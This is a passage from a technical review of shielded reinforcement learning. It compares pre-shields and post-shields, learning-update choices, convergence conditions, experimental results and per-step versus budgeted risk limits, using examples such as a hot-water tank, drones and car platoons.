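A shield that makes mistakes early in training can cause a similar problem. Suppose it wrongly allows "open" a few times at 95 litres, and each time nothing overflows and the heater saves energy. The learner's value for "open" rises, so it keeps proposing "open" after the shield has learned to block it. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) describe this problem in *RECREG* for shields that learn which actions are safe. They argue that crediting the proposed action with the reward received does not solve it.

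When the shield rejects a proposed action, their learner moves that action's value towards zero and updates the executed action's value in the normal way. Their proof that this works assumes that no reward is negative, so that zero is the lowest possible value. In the tank, where every reward is negative, zero would be the highest value, and the update would encourage the learner to propose "open". Before using this method there, an engineer would have to add a constant to all the rewards so that none is negative.

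### Which algorithms can use which tuple

An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions that another policy chose. It can therefore treat the shield as an expert and store the executed action (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024, *Safety Filtering While Training*). An on-policy algorithm, such as PPO, assumes its data come from its current policy, so it has to store the action it proposed.

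Updating the policy as if it had chosen the executed actions can bias it towards the shield's replacements. Suppose a policy controlling a valve chooses "open" with probability 0.6, "trickle" with probability 0.3 and "close" with probability 0.1, and the shield always replaces "open" with "close". Suppose also that every result is one unit better than expected, so no action is better than another. With the proposed actions, the average gradient for the "close" score is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1, or zero. With the executed actions, "close" appears 70 percent of the time and the average gradient is 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.6, so the policy shifts strongly towards closing the valve only because the shield closes it so often.

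Krasowski and colleagues saw this effect in their benchmark, where storing the executed action clearly harmed PPO. Storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the best results overall. They recommend this method where possible, and recommend storing the executed action only with off-policy algorithms.

Krasowski and colleagues also discuss work by Gros and colleagues on shields that move a proposal to the nearest safe action. Gros and colleagues found that Q-learning needs no change if it uses the naive tuple, but they argue that in policy-gradient algorithms the gradient must account for the shield's correction. Krasowski and colleagues consider it unclear whether this is necessary in practice or whether a penalty is enough.

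This issue does not arise when a pre-shield gives the learner a finite list of actions, because the naive and safe-action tuples are identical. If a mask rescales continuous actions, the learner should store the action it originally chose, because Krasowski and colleagues warn that storing the rescaled action makes learning inconsistent.

### Setting the penalty

When actions are numbers, the penalty can depend on how far the shield moved the proposal. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract $\alpha \lVert a - a' \rVert^2$ from the reward, where $a$ is the proposal, $a'$ is the executed action and $\alpha$ is here the weight of the penalty. If the largest safe flow into the tank is 1 litre per second, the penalty is $0.81\alpha$ for a proposal of 1.9 but only $0.01\alpha$ for a proposal of 1.1, whereas a constant penalty would be the same for both. The squared distance worked best in their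 experiments.

In theory, a penalty for proposing unsafe actions does not change which safe policy is best, because the best one never proposes an unsafe action and so never incurs the penalty. But Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues caution that the penalty's weight affects the learned behaviour in practice, and that there is no guarantee the learned policy will be free of unsafe proposals. A learner that still explores at random will sometimes incur the penalty near the edge of the permitted set, and it may learn to avoid that region even where the best route passes through it.

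### Several updates from one step

A learner that ranks several actions can learn more from each step. Suppose the tank holds 98.5 litres and the learner ranks "open" first and "trickle" second. Both could overflow the tank, so the shield rejects them and closes the valve. The learner can then update on all three actions. If all $k$ ranked actions are unsafe, Alshiekh and colleagues allow $k + 1$ updates, one for each rejected action and one for the executed action. The rejected actions can receive either a penalty or the reward that followed the executed action.

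These extra updates carry no risk because the learner finds out that an action is forbidden without executing it. An unshielded learner would have to overflow the tank to learn the same thing.

### Why learning can still converge

Many learning algorithms have been proved to converge on any Markov decision process, given enough exploration and suitable learning rates. Alshiekh and colleagues extend these proofs to shielded learning by treating the shield as part of the environment. The shield and the environment together form a new Markov decision process in which the learner works.

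For a post-shield, Krasowski and colleagues write out the new process. Let $p(s' \mid s,a)$ be the original probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, let $P(s)$ be the permitted set, and let $\rho(b \mid s)$ be the probability that the shield picks $b$ as the replacement. Then

$$p'(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } a \in P(s) \\ \sum_{b \in P(s)} \rho(b \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s,b) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

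The rewards change in the same way. In the new process, proposing "open" at 95 litres has the effects of "close". Every proposal has fixed probabilities and an average reward, which is all the convergence proofs require. The argument is simpler for a pre-shield, because the new process only has fewer actions, and the remaining actions keep their probabilities.

Two conditions must hold. First, the replacement rule $\rho$ must not change during training, though it may be random and may depend on the state and the learner's ranking. Suppose closing the valve is worth −11 and trickling is worth −8. If the shield first replaces "open" with "close" and later with "trickle", the learner's estimate of −11 for "open" becomes wrong. A shield that substitutes the safe action with the highest Q-value breaks this condition while the Q-values are still changing. A learner that updates only executed actions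 is less affected, because "close" has the same effect under any replacement rule.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states this condition for both positions: the corrections and restrictions must not change. It also suggests adapting a shield's risk threshold as the agent becomes more proficient, which the simple convergence argument doesn't cover. Goodall and Belardinelli prove convergence for a shield whose set of blocked actions approaches a fixed set as the shield learns. The learner's estimates then approach the best values available under those restrictions. The proof covers tables of states and actions, and the shield may let unsafe actions through before it has settled.

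The second condition is that the learner sees the shield's state. Suppose it sees only that the tank holds 50 litres and the valve is closed. If the valve closed a minute ago, the action "open" opens it, and the result is worth −8. If the valve closed one second ago, the shield keeps it closed, and the result is worth −12. If the two cases are equally common, the learner's estimate for "open" will be about −10. If its policy then changes so that the second case makes up 80 percent of its visits, the average becomes −11.2. Because the estimate and the policy depend on each other, the estimate has no fixed value to converge to.

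The shield's state can be a large extra input. The learner doesn't need it if its observations already contain the same information, such as the water level, the valve's position and the time since the valve last moved. Alshiekh and colleagues give a simple case in which the rules concern only one moment at a time and the latest observation determines the state of the abstract model.

### How good the final policy can be

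A learner can converge to the best policy its shield allows and still perform poorly if the shield is very restrictive. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a shield doesn't reduce long-run performance if it is maximally permissive. The safety filter in the paper checks and replaces proposed actions, so it is a post-shield by position.

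The best return achievable with the shield equals the best return of any policy that never risks a violation. The shield leaves every action of the best such policy unchanged, so the best shielded policy achieves at least the same return. It cannot do better, because the shield lets only safe actions through, and the actions executed under it therefore always form a safe policy. The replacement rule doesn't affect this result, since an optimal learner can always propose the best safe action, but it may affect how quickly the learner finds an optimal policy.

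The theorem assumes that training starts in the winning region, that the environment and the shield do not change over time, and that the same shield stays in place at deployment. The first assumption can take work to satisfy. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, for example, draw random starting states and discard those from which their filter cannot find a safe plan.

Oh and colleagues also trained a simulated car on two tasks, with five runs of each method. Their filters were learned approximations, so the experiments illustrate the theorem but do not exactly meet its assumptions. One filter let an action through only if, in simulation, a fallback policy could afterwards bring the car to a known safe state, such as a standstill. It allowed no violations in training. The car's final reward for driving to a goal was nearly the same with this filter as without one, but when the task was to circle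 quickly inside a walled square, the car learned faster with the filter and ended with a higher reward. Fast circling brings the car close to the walls, so the filter had more useless crashes to prevent.

### Why the shield has to stay on

A controller trained with a pre-shield or a post-shield does not learn to be safe without it. Under a pre-shield, the controller gets no experience of forbidden actions, which is why the controllers that Huang and Ontañón trained chose invalid actions once the masks were removed.

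Under a post-shield, what the controller learns depends on the learning tuple. With the naive tuple, an optimal policy can include unsafe proposals, because the shield always replaces them with safe actions. If the learner updates only executed actions, a forbidden action may keep a high value because no experience corrects it. A penalty makes unsafe proposals rarer, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still make them.

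Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues likewise warn that a learner may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it. They accept this because they keep the filter on. Adding the filter only after training can also hurt performance, as they showed with a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor drone. A PPO controller trained without the filter followed its reference path poorly once the filter began to correct it. One trained with the filter flew more smoothly and stayed closer to the path.

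### The first experiments, from 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shielded learning on several small tasks. In one, a robot in a 15-by-9 grid had to visit two coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or a second robot that circled the centre. The learner used a Q-table with a post-shield. The researchers varied whether it proposed one action or a ranking of three, and whether it was penalized for rejected proposals. Only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. The others settled on a longer route.

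A longer ranking allows up to four updates per step, compared with two for a ranking of one, and lets the shield choose a replacement that the learner rated highly. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. It does show that penalties can lead to a worse policy, although in theory the best safe policy never incurs them.

In a 9-by-9 grid with bombs, an unshielded learner with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward. A shielded learner that ranked three actions reached it and learned faster, even though it also received penalties. On the hot-water tank, Q-learning and a related algorithm, SARSA, both found an optimal policy with and without a shield, but needed much less time with one. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with its shield, but without one it learned more slowly and was still crashing at the end of training.

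In *Seaquest*, an Atari game about a submarine, the score was, by contrast, about the same with and without the shield. The learner saw only the screen, and the shield enforced two rules: surface before the oxygen runs out, and do not surface without a diver while there is enough oxygen. The shield prevented all violations of these rules, but the unchanged score shows that shielding does not always speed up learning.

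### Pre-shields in more recent experiments

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2025, demonstrates pre-shields with a simulated drone that delivers packages on a grid. The learner was a version of PPO that accepts action masks. In the first demonstration, the drone had to avoid buildings and a second drone, which was modeled in the shield as trying to hit it. Averaged over five runs, the shielded learner never crashed and reached its final reward in a fraction of the time the unshielded learner took. The unshielded learner achieved a similar reward only after many collisions. Avoiding the second drone was the hard part of the task, and the shield prevented those collisions from the first step.

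In the second demonstration, wind could push the drone off course with a probability of 5 percent. The shield looked 20 steps ahead and forbade actions whose crash risk exceeded a limit of 0, 0.03 or 0.05:

| Shield | Learned path | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest and narrowest, close to the buildings | Most violations |
| Risk limit 0.03 or 0.05 | Between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls | Fastest learning and highest reward |
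| Risk limit 0 | Longest, around the building | Fewest violations, but a lower final reward |

Permitting a little risk gave better results than permitting none or setting no limit. With a limit of 0, the drone could not use the passage between the buildings, so more training would not have shortened its path. With no limit, the learner had to discover the danger by crashing.

Pranger and Könighofer obtained similar results in 2026 with their TempestPy library, again using pre-shields and averaging over five runs. In the grid world with slippery tiles, the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into the lava. At both risk thresholds, 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded learners earned high rewards early and had few accidents. The unshielded learner also reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training, so a good average reward does not mean that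 accidents have stopped.

In the other world, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary, and each step reduced its reward by 0.01. With a threshold of 0, the shielded learner soon reached the goal reliably. The unshielded learner never found a good way to avoid the adversary, and its reward stayed low.

These tasks favour shielding because most of the difficulty lies in avoiding danger, which the shield does for the learner, and because the shield's model in the TempestPy worlds matches the environment exactly. A model of a real machine would be less accurate, and a shield built from it would probably forbid more than necessary or miss some dangers.

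### When blocked exploration does harm

A shield that prevents mistakes during training also prevents the controller from learning from them. Krasowski and colleagues note that unshielded learners may understand an environment's dynamics better because they also explore unsafe actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds that unsafe states can help an agent generalise, and that a restrictive shield may keep it from finding the best policy. According to the article, corrections by a post-shield are particularly likely to reduce learning performance.

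A post-shield changes which safe actions the learner experiences. If it replaces every unsafe action with braking, the learner experiences mostly braking near danger. If it moves each unsafe action to the nearest safe one, the learner mostly experiences the edge of the permitted set. Krasowski and colleagues point out that replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones explores the permitted set more evenly. A mask instead lets the learner use its own exploration strategy within the permitted set.

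The theorem by Oh and colleagues only partly answers this objection, because it concerns the final policy under a maximally permissive shield. They leave the speed of learning to future work. Shields built from cautious models also forbid some actions that are actually safe, such as opening the tank's valve at 94 litres when the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second. If the heater costs least to run when the level stays above 93 litres, the learner cannot discover this saving, however long it trains.

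Updating the shield during training could remove such restrictions, but the data needed for the update may require actions that the shield blocks. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that is continually revised from new experience. It identifies a trade-off between safety and exploration, because the learner has to gather data both within and beyond the actions that the current shield allows. For the tank, an engineer can avoid this trade-off by measuring the inflow at a low water level, where opening the valve is safe.

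## Experiments that compare the two positions

Oh and colleagues proved that a maximally permissive shield doesn't reduce the best achievable return, but their theorem doesn't establish which kind of shield produces the better controller after limited training. Three experimental studies address that question, and their results seem to conflict. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues found that pre-shields beat post-shields. In a benchmark published the same year, Krasowski and colleagues found that replacing unsafe actions beat masking them. In 2020, Bloem and colleagues found that controllers trained under a shield did worse than controllers shielded only after training.

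### Five control problems

Brorholt and colleagues used five simulated problems: the bouncing ball, a random walk that has to cross a line before time runs out, a car that follows another as closely as possible, a voltage converter and an oil pump. Each has a penalty to minimize. The walker, for example, can take faster steps for a higher penalty, and the converter should hold its output within half a volt of 15 volts while switching as little as possible.

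For each problem, they trained three kinds of agent. The first had no shield, only a penalty of 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 for each safety violation. The second trained the same way, but a shield corrected its actions at deployment. The third could choose only permitted actions from the start of training. They trained and evaluated every agent ten times, with 1,000 simulated runs per evaluation, and left the penalty out of the final cost.

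Larger penalties made the unshielded agents safer but never guaranteed safety. Unshielded agents trained with small penalties had the lowest costs of all, but they broke the safety rules. Shielded agents did better if they had trained with the shield. Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent trained without a shield may learn a strategy that contradicts the shield, so the corrections hurt its performance more. For the ball, training with the shield also converged faster and gave a simpler strategy, since the agent never explored the unsafe region.

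### Interventions against cost

For the car-following problem, Brorholt and colleagues tested whether a better replacement rule could close the gap. They took an agent trained without a shield for 12,000 episodes, with a penalty of 10, and compared four replacement rules. One picked uniformly among the safe actions. Two used another 4,000 episodes to learn which replacements to make, one to minimize interventions and the other to minimize cost. The last picked the safe action to which the agent assigned the best Q-value.

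| Arrangement | Cost | Change in cost | Interventions | Change in interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-shield, uniform choice | 11,371 | | 13.50 | |
| Post-shield, fewest interventions | 11,791 | +3.7% | 11.43 | −15.3% |
| Post-shield, lowest cost | 10,768 | −5.3% | 17.43 | +29.1% |
| Post-shield, agent's preference | 11,493 | +1.1% | 14.55 | +7.8% |
| Pre-shield, also active in training | 6,912 | −39.2% | Not applicable | |

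The paper prints the cost change for the agent's preference as −1.1 percent, but 11,493 is more than 11,371, so the sign should be positive.

The rule with the lowest cost needed 52 percent more interventions than the rule with the fewest, and its cost was 9 percent lower. This may be because a replacement action that keeps the car close to the one in front lowers the cost, but also leaves the car where the agent's next proposal is likely to be unsafe. Tuning a post-shield to intervene rarely may therefore make the system worse at its task. Choosing replacements by the agent's preference led to slightly more interventions and a slightly higher cost than choosing uniformly at random, perhaps because the agent had learned its Q-values without a shield. However, the table gives no spread, so a difference of 1 percent may be due to chance.

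Even the best-scoring rule closed only 603 points of the 4,459-point gap between the uniform rule and the pre-shielded agent, or about 14 percent.

The row for the agent's preference also helps to separate the shield's position from the phase in which it is added (training or deployment). If an engineer adds a pre-shield to the finished agent at deployment, the agent picks the permitted action with the best Q-value. A post-shield with the preference rule produces the same behaviour, because it passes on the agent's preferred action if that is safe and otherwise executes the best safe one. The cost of 11,493 therefore also applies to a pre-shield added after training.

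When the shield was active only at deployment, replacing a uniform post-shield with a pre-shield changed the cost by about 1 percent. Using the pre-shield in training as well reduced the cost by 40 percent, from 11,493 to 6,912. In this problem, nearly all of the advantage that the paper credits to pre-shielding came from training with a shield. The study did not include an agent trained under a post-shield, so it is unknown whether such an agent would have done as well.

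### Car platoons

In the platoon experiments described earlier, Bloem and colleagues trained agents under a post-shield. They varied when the shield was active (never, only at execution, or in both training and execution) but not its position.

The cars could drive at up to 20 metres per second. In every time unit, the controller chose whether each following car would brake, hold its speed or accelerate. It earned more reward for smaller total distances between the cars, and lost reward if a gap shrank to 5 metres or grew beyond 200. A simulation ended at a crash or after 2,000 time units.

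| Cars | Crashes without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward, shield only at execution | Reward, shield in training and execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

The paper's text gives 1,000 simulations per controller, while the table's caption gives 10,000. Only the smaller number fits the other results. With ten cars, the unshielded controller crashed 983 times, and its runs lasted 544 time units on average. If there had been 10,000 runs, more than 9,000 would have lasted the full 2,000 units, and the average would have been above 1,800. The controller therefore crashed in 98 percent of its runs, not 10 percent.

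For every platoon size, the controller shielded only at execution earned a higher reward than the one also shielded during training. The difference ranged from 28 percent with eight cars to 78 percent with ten. The six-car platoon is the clearest case, because its unshielded controller never crashed in testing. Adding a shield to that controller lowered its reward by only 3 percent, from 638 to 617, while the controller trained with the shield earned 375.

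The shield itself cannot have imposed this limit, because both controllers ran under the same kind of shield at execution. The shielded learner could have found the policy that earned 617, but did not find it during training.

The paper offers no explanation and calls for more experiments. One possibility is that the post-shield turned several different proposals into the same braking manoeuvre. They would then all earn the same reward, which would not show the learner which of them was nearly right. Another possibility is that the two learners trained on different situations, because an unshielded training episode ended at a crash and the next began from new random positions and speeds, while a shielded episode always ran for 2,000 time units.

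The overall pattern holds for all five platoon sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But all five were tested with the same simulator and learning set-up, and Bloem and colleagues note that each controller settled in a local optimum, which makes the individual rewards hard to compare. For example, the unshielded controller for four cars oddly received a higher reward than the one for two.

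### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues kept the shield on throughout and varied how it acted. They compared three post-shields (replacement by a random safe action, replacement by a failsafe controller, and projection to the nearest safe action) with one pre-shield (masking). All four used the same set of safe states, so none benefited from a more permissive safety analysis.

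The tasks were to balance an inverted pendulum and to hold a simulated quadrotor steady in a vertical plane while random disturbances pushed it. The learners were PPO with continuous actions, PPO with a fixed list of actions, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), and two continuous-action algorithms, TD3 and SAC. Each combination had ten training runs, each lasting 60,000 steps for the pendulum or 200,000 for the quadrotor.

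On the pendulum, most shielded controllers ended up with nearly the same reward. The quadrotor was harder, and the methods differed more clearly on it. The table gives the average quadrotor rewards at deployment for learners that recorded their own proposals and received no penalty. Values closer to zero are better.

| Learner | Actions | Random safe action | Failsafe action | Projection | Masking |
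|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Continuous | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| TD3 | Continuous | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| PPO | Discrete | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| DQN | Discrete | About −0.06 | About −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

With SAC, random replacement again did better than projection, at −0.15 against −0.20. Averaged over all five learners, random replacement was the best method in training, which is why the paper concludes that replacement performs best.

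The result is weaker evidence about position than it seems, because the replacement rule made about as much difference as the choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield. Random replacement beat masking with three of the four learners in the table, but failsafe replacement beat it with only two. Projection, which is also a post-shield, had the same average as masking over these four learners, about −0.25.

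The mask for continuous actions was also at a disadvantage because its box-shaped permitted set could leave out many safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues describe its results on the quadrotor as mixed. But this approximation cannot fully explain the mask's weaker results. The mask still trailed random replacement with discrete actions, where masking needs no such approximation, and TD3, which uses continuous actions, did best with the mask.

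Some of these differences may be noise. For discrete PPO, the averages for masking and random replacement differ by 0.12, but the standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.16. For DQN with a mask, the standard deviation is larger than the average.

For the learners with continuous actions, having a shield mattered much more than which shield they had. Without one, they earned rewards between −0.86 and −0.90 on the quadrotor and violated the safety limits almost constantly. But discrete PPO learned the task well without a shield, with a reward of −0.11 and no violations at deployment.

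Penalizing unsafe proposals improved both replacement and projection on average. The effect was largest for discrete PPO with failsafe replacement, where the penalty raised the reward from −0.34 to −0.19 and reduced the share of steps with an intervention from 41 percent to 1 percent. But TD3 with random replacement did slightly worse with the penalty, with a reward of −0.21 instead of −0.19.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

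The studies cover different combinations of position and phase:

| | Shield active in training and deployment | Shield active only at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-shield | Brorholt and colleagues; Krasowski and colleagues | Brorholt and colleagues, through the equivalent preference rule |
| Post-shield | Bloem and colleagues; Krasowski and colleagues | Brorholt and colleagues; Bloem and colleagues |

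The two studies from 2023 are compatible because their post-shielded agents trained differently. The agents that compared poorly with a pre-shield had trained without any shield, while those that compared well with a mask had trained with their post-shield. Both results would hold if training under a shield helps a great deal and the shield's position matters little.

The platoon results are harder to reconcile with the others. Brorholt and colleagues and Bloem and colleagues both tested a car that follows another car. Training with a pre-shield greatly improved the result in one study, while training with a post-shield harmed it in the other. This suggests that a pre-shield may be the better choice during training, but the learning algorithms, rewards and shields also differed, so the comparison is only tentative evidence.

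Training with a post-shield can also improve a controller, as it did for the drone controller of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, a penalty for unsafe proposals helped, so how the learner finds out about a correction may matter more than the correction itself.

The earlier studies that Krasowski and colleagues summarize do not settle which position is better. In a cruise-control task, Brosowsky and colleagues found that masking converged slightly faster than projection. Wang found that a masked controller reached its goals less often than a projected one, but the masked controller had only three actions, while the projected one had a continuous range. Könighofer and colleagues reported that shields improved learning whether they masked actions or replaced them.

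### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent comparison. It treats the same projection as part of the environment in one version and as part of the policy in the other. In the environment version, the learner outputs an action and the projection happens outside the learner, as with an ordinary post-shield. In the policy version, the projection is the last layer of the learner's own network, so the learner outputs only safe actions and can calculate how the projection changes each action.

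The policy version resembles a pre-shield in that the controller has to take in the safety constraints and act within them. However, the network still produces an unsafe action first and then corrects it, so the policy version is not a true mask.

Markgraf and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, both versions have the same optimal values. The two versions can still learn differently because of what the paper calls action aliasing. In the earlier tank example, projection turns proposals of 1.2 and 1.9 litres per second into the same flow of 1 litre per second, so both proposals earn the same reward.

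In the policy version, a small change to a proposal of 1.9 would not change the executed flow, so the gradient the learner calculates is zero and does not move the proposal back towards the permitted set. In the environment version, the learner estimates the value of each proposal from experience. A perfect estimate would also be flat between 1.2 and 1.9, but a neural network's imperfect estimate usually has some slope, so learning can continue.

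The experiments covered a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a navigation task, with seven training runs for each method. The results depended on the learning algorithm:

- With A2C, which draws its actions at random and estimates the value of states rather than actions, the two versions are mathematically the same and earned the same returns.
- With TD3, whose policy gives one definite action for each state, the environment version did clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the results were close. Several training runs of the policy version never converged.
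- With an added term that pushed unsafe proposals back towards the permitted set, the policy version recovered. On every task, at least one form of this correction matched or beat the environment version with a penalty, but training took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

The best form of correction depended on the task. On the pendulum, the quadrotor and the energy system, the best actions usually lay inside the permitted set, and learning the long-term consequences of unsafe proposals helped. In the navigation task, the shortest route ran close to the obstacles, so the best actions lay at the edge of the set. A simpler correction that only moved proposals to the edge worked better there, and with A2C every correction slightly reduced the return.

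Other recent experiments compare a shield with no shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025), a filter helped a planner for a drifting car train faster and earn a higher average reward. The filter changed the planner's output heavily at first and less as training went on. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in the game *Seaquest*, every agent trained with a shield did better and converged faster than an unshielded one, even when the shield was not the best available. In the paper's second task, a mine pump, agents learned faster when the shield strictly enforced the rule that high water must switch on the pump. The paper attributes this to the rule's agreement with the reward. That may also explain why Alshiekh and colleagues, who used different rules, saw no gain in *Seaquest*.

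*Learning When to Act* (2026) removes the shield from a controller that decides both what to do and how long to wait before acting again. The shielded controllers needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps per episode. The paper credits the shield with guiding training and providing a minimum level of safety at deployment, but the experiment removes it from both phases and so cannot separate these effects. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a touchdown game, calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy then learns tactics that avoid being overruled. The platoon experiments would support the opposite choice.

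### How to isolate position

An experiment comparing the two positions has to use the same permitted set, learning algorithm, network and amount of training for both. TempestPy, the library by Pranger and Könighofer, makes this practical because it can build a pre-shield and a post-shield from the same risk values. Its published tests compare only a pre-shield with no shield, but their slippery grid world would also suit this comparison. Every run could use MaskablePPO, with a mask that allows all actions when there is no pre-shield.

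The experiment would need at least five arrangements:

| Arrangement | During training | At deployment |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mask | Mask |
| B | Post-shield that draws again from the policy until the action is safe | Same post-shield |
| C | Post-shield with a fixed replacement | Same post-shield |
| D | No shield | Mask |
| E | No shield | Post-shield with a fixed replacement |

Arrangements A and B are the most important pair to compare. For a given network, drawing again gives the same action probabilities as masking, so both learners would act identically at the start. They differ only in what they learn from each step. The learner in B updates the action it first proposed, using its original probabilities, while the learner in A updates the executed action, using the masked probabilities. Any difference in their final rewards would come from this update.

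If the learner in B instead recorded the executed action and used the masked probabilities, its update would be the same as in A, and position would have no effect. But the learner needs the whole set of permitted actions to calculate those probabilities, and a pre-shield supplies that set while an ordinary post-shield does not. For a policy that chooses at random from a list, the effect of position on learning therefore depends only on the replacement rule and the information available for the update.

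Comparing B with C would measure the effect of the replacement rule, and comparing A with D would measure the effect of training with a mask. Comparing C with E would repeat the platoon comparison on a new task. A post-shield that draws again only at deployment needs no separate test, because it would behave exactly like D. Rerunning B and C with a penalty for unsafe proposals would show whether the penalty makes up for the missing information.

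The number of training runs matters as much as the design. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.15, as the quadrotor results suggest, detecting a true difference of 0.12 four times out of five takes roughly 25 runs per arrangement at the usual 5 percent significance level. Krasowski and colleagues had ten. Larger studies are feasible in simulation. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) covers 880 trained agents, with four kinds of runtime assurance and a control group without any. It also examines whether agents come to depend on the assurance. An engineer could test for that here by running each trained controller again without its shield.

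The tasks should include one where the best actions lie well inside the permitted set, such as balancing a pendulum, and one where they lie at its edge, such as following a car closely. A penalty that speeds up learning in the first kind of task can hinder the controller in the second, so an experiment with only one kind could favour either position, depending on which kind it used.

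## Guarantees when safety is uncertain or progress is required

If the system must never violate a safety property and the abstract model is correct, a pre-shield and a post-shield give the same guarantee, because both allow the system to execute only actions from the same permitted set. The guarantee is harder to obtain when the designer accepts a small risk, when the controller must also make progress, or when the model no longer matches the real system.

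### Small risks add up

In many environments, no controller can rule out an accident. A shield that permitted only actions with no risk would then forbid almost every action, so designers limit the probability of a violation. The risk of an action, defined as in TempestPy but without a time limit, is the probability of a violation if the controller takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. A threshold shield permits an action if its risk is at most $\delta$. At every step, the shield assumes that the controller will act as safely as possible afterwards, but nothing requires the controller to do so.

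Suppose the hot-water tank's controller has two opportunities a day to save energy by opening the valve at a high water level. Each opening has a 0.08 probability of making the tank overflow, and waiting has none. The designer accepts an overflow probability of at most 0.1 per day. Opening once stays within that limit, but opening both times gives a probability of 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.08, or about 0.154. A threshold shield with $\delta$ = 0.1 permits both openings because it checks each one separately, and each has a risk of only 0.08. With ten openings a day, the overflow probability would reach about 0.57. The risk limits in the delivery-drone demonstration also applied to each action, not to each flight.

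At the second opportunity, the designer can allow the opening anyway, allow it only if enough of the day's risk budget remains, or forbid risky openings altogether. Heck and colleagues define two shields that keep a budget. Their optimistic shield adds up the extra risk that the controller has taken so far:

$$\text{spent} = \sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\big[\text{risk}(s_k,d_k) - p_{\min}(s_k)\big]$$

Here, $d_k$ is the controller's probability distribution over actions at step $k$, $\text{risk}(s_k,d_k)$ is the average risk under that distribution, $p_{\min}(s_k)$ is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from state $s_k$, and $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of reaching this point. The first opening uses 0.08 of the limit. A second would add 0.92 × 0.08 and push the total over the limit, so the shield blocks it.

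The pessimistic shield starts from the worst case, in which the controller opens the valve both times. This case exceeds the limit by 0.054, so the shield blocks risky actions until safe ones have lowered the worst case by that amount. Waiting at the first opportunity lowers it by 0.074, after which the controller may open. For a controller that always wants to open the valve, the options compare as follows:

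| Shield | First opportunity | Second opportunity | Overflow probability per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.1 per action | Open | Open | 0.154 |
| Optimistic | Open | Wait | 0.08 |
| Pessimistic | Wait | Open | 0.08 |
| Absolute safety | Wait | Wait | 0 |

The limit covers only one day, so risk also accumulates across days. A controller that took the full 0.1 risk every day would have a 96 percent probability of overflowing the tank at least once in a 30-day month.

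### No safe shield permits every safe policy

The optimistic shield stayed within the limit in this example because there was only one way to reach the second opportunity. Its accounting fails when chance can lead to different situations, because the shield encounters only one of them in a single run.

Heck and colleagues prove this with a five-state model. In the tank example, suppose each day is equally likely to be hot or cold. Whatever the weather, the controller can choose a safe action or one that certainly causes an overflow, and the limit on the probability of overflow is 0.5. A policy that causes an overflow only on hot days meets the limit, as does one that causes an overflow only on cold days, but a policy that causes an overflow on both exceeds it.

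Suppose the controller proposes the dangerous action on a hot day. If the shield blocks it, it interferes with a policy that may be within the limit. If the shield permits it, it has to block the dangerous action on cold days, which interferes with a policy that takes it only on those days. On a hot day, the shield can't observe what the controller would have done on a cold one. The optimistic shield counts 0.5 as used in either case, so it permits both actions and ends up with an overflow probability of 1, while the pessimistic shield permits neither action.

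For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which no shield can both keep every controller within the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Placing the shield before the controller doesn't help, because a pre-shield must also select which actions to offer on a hot day without information about what the controller does on cold days. This problem doesn't arise with absolute safety, because an action that is safe on hot days stays safe whatever the controller does on cold days.

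The optimistic budget shield never blocks a policy that meets the risk limit, but the total risk may exceed that limit. The pessimistic budget shield always keeps the total risk within the limit, but it blocks many policies that would have been safe. In the experiments, it was about as restrictive as a shield for absolute safety.

A better compromise is to decide in advance where the controller may take risks. For example, a shield could permit the dangerous action on hot days only, or with a probability of up to 0.3 on hot days and 0.7 on cold ones. Both options reach the limit of 0.5 exactly. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it can't allow any further policy without breaking the limit. They prove that saturated shields always exist, but there are generally many of them and no mathematical reason to prefer one, so the designer has to choose which risks are worth taking.

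### Building a shield from a controller's record

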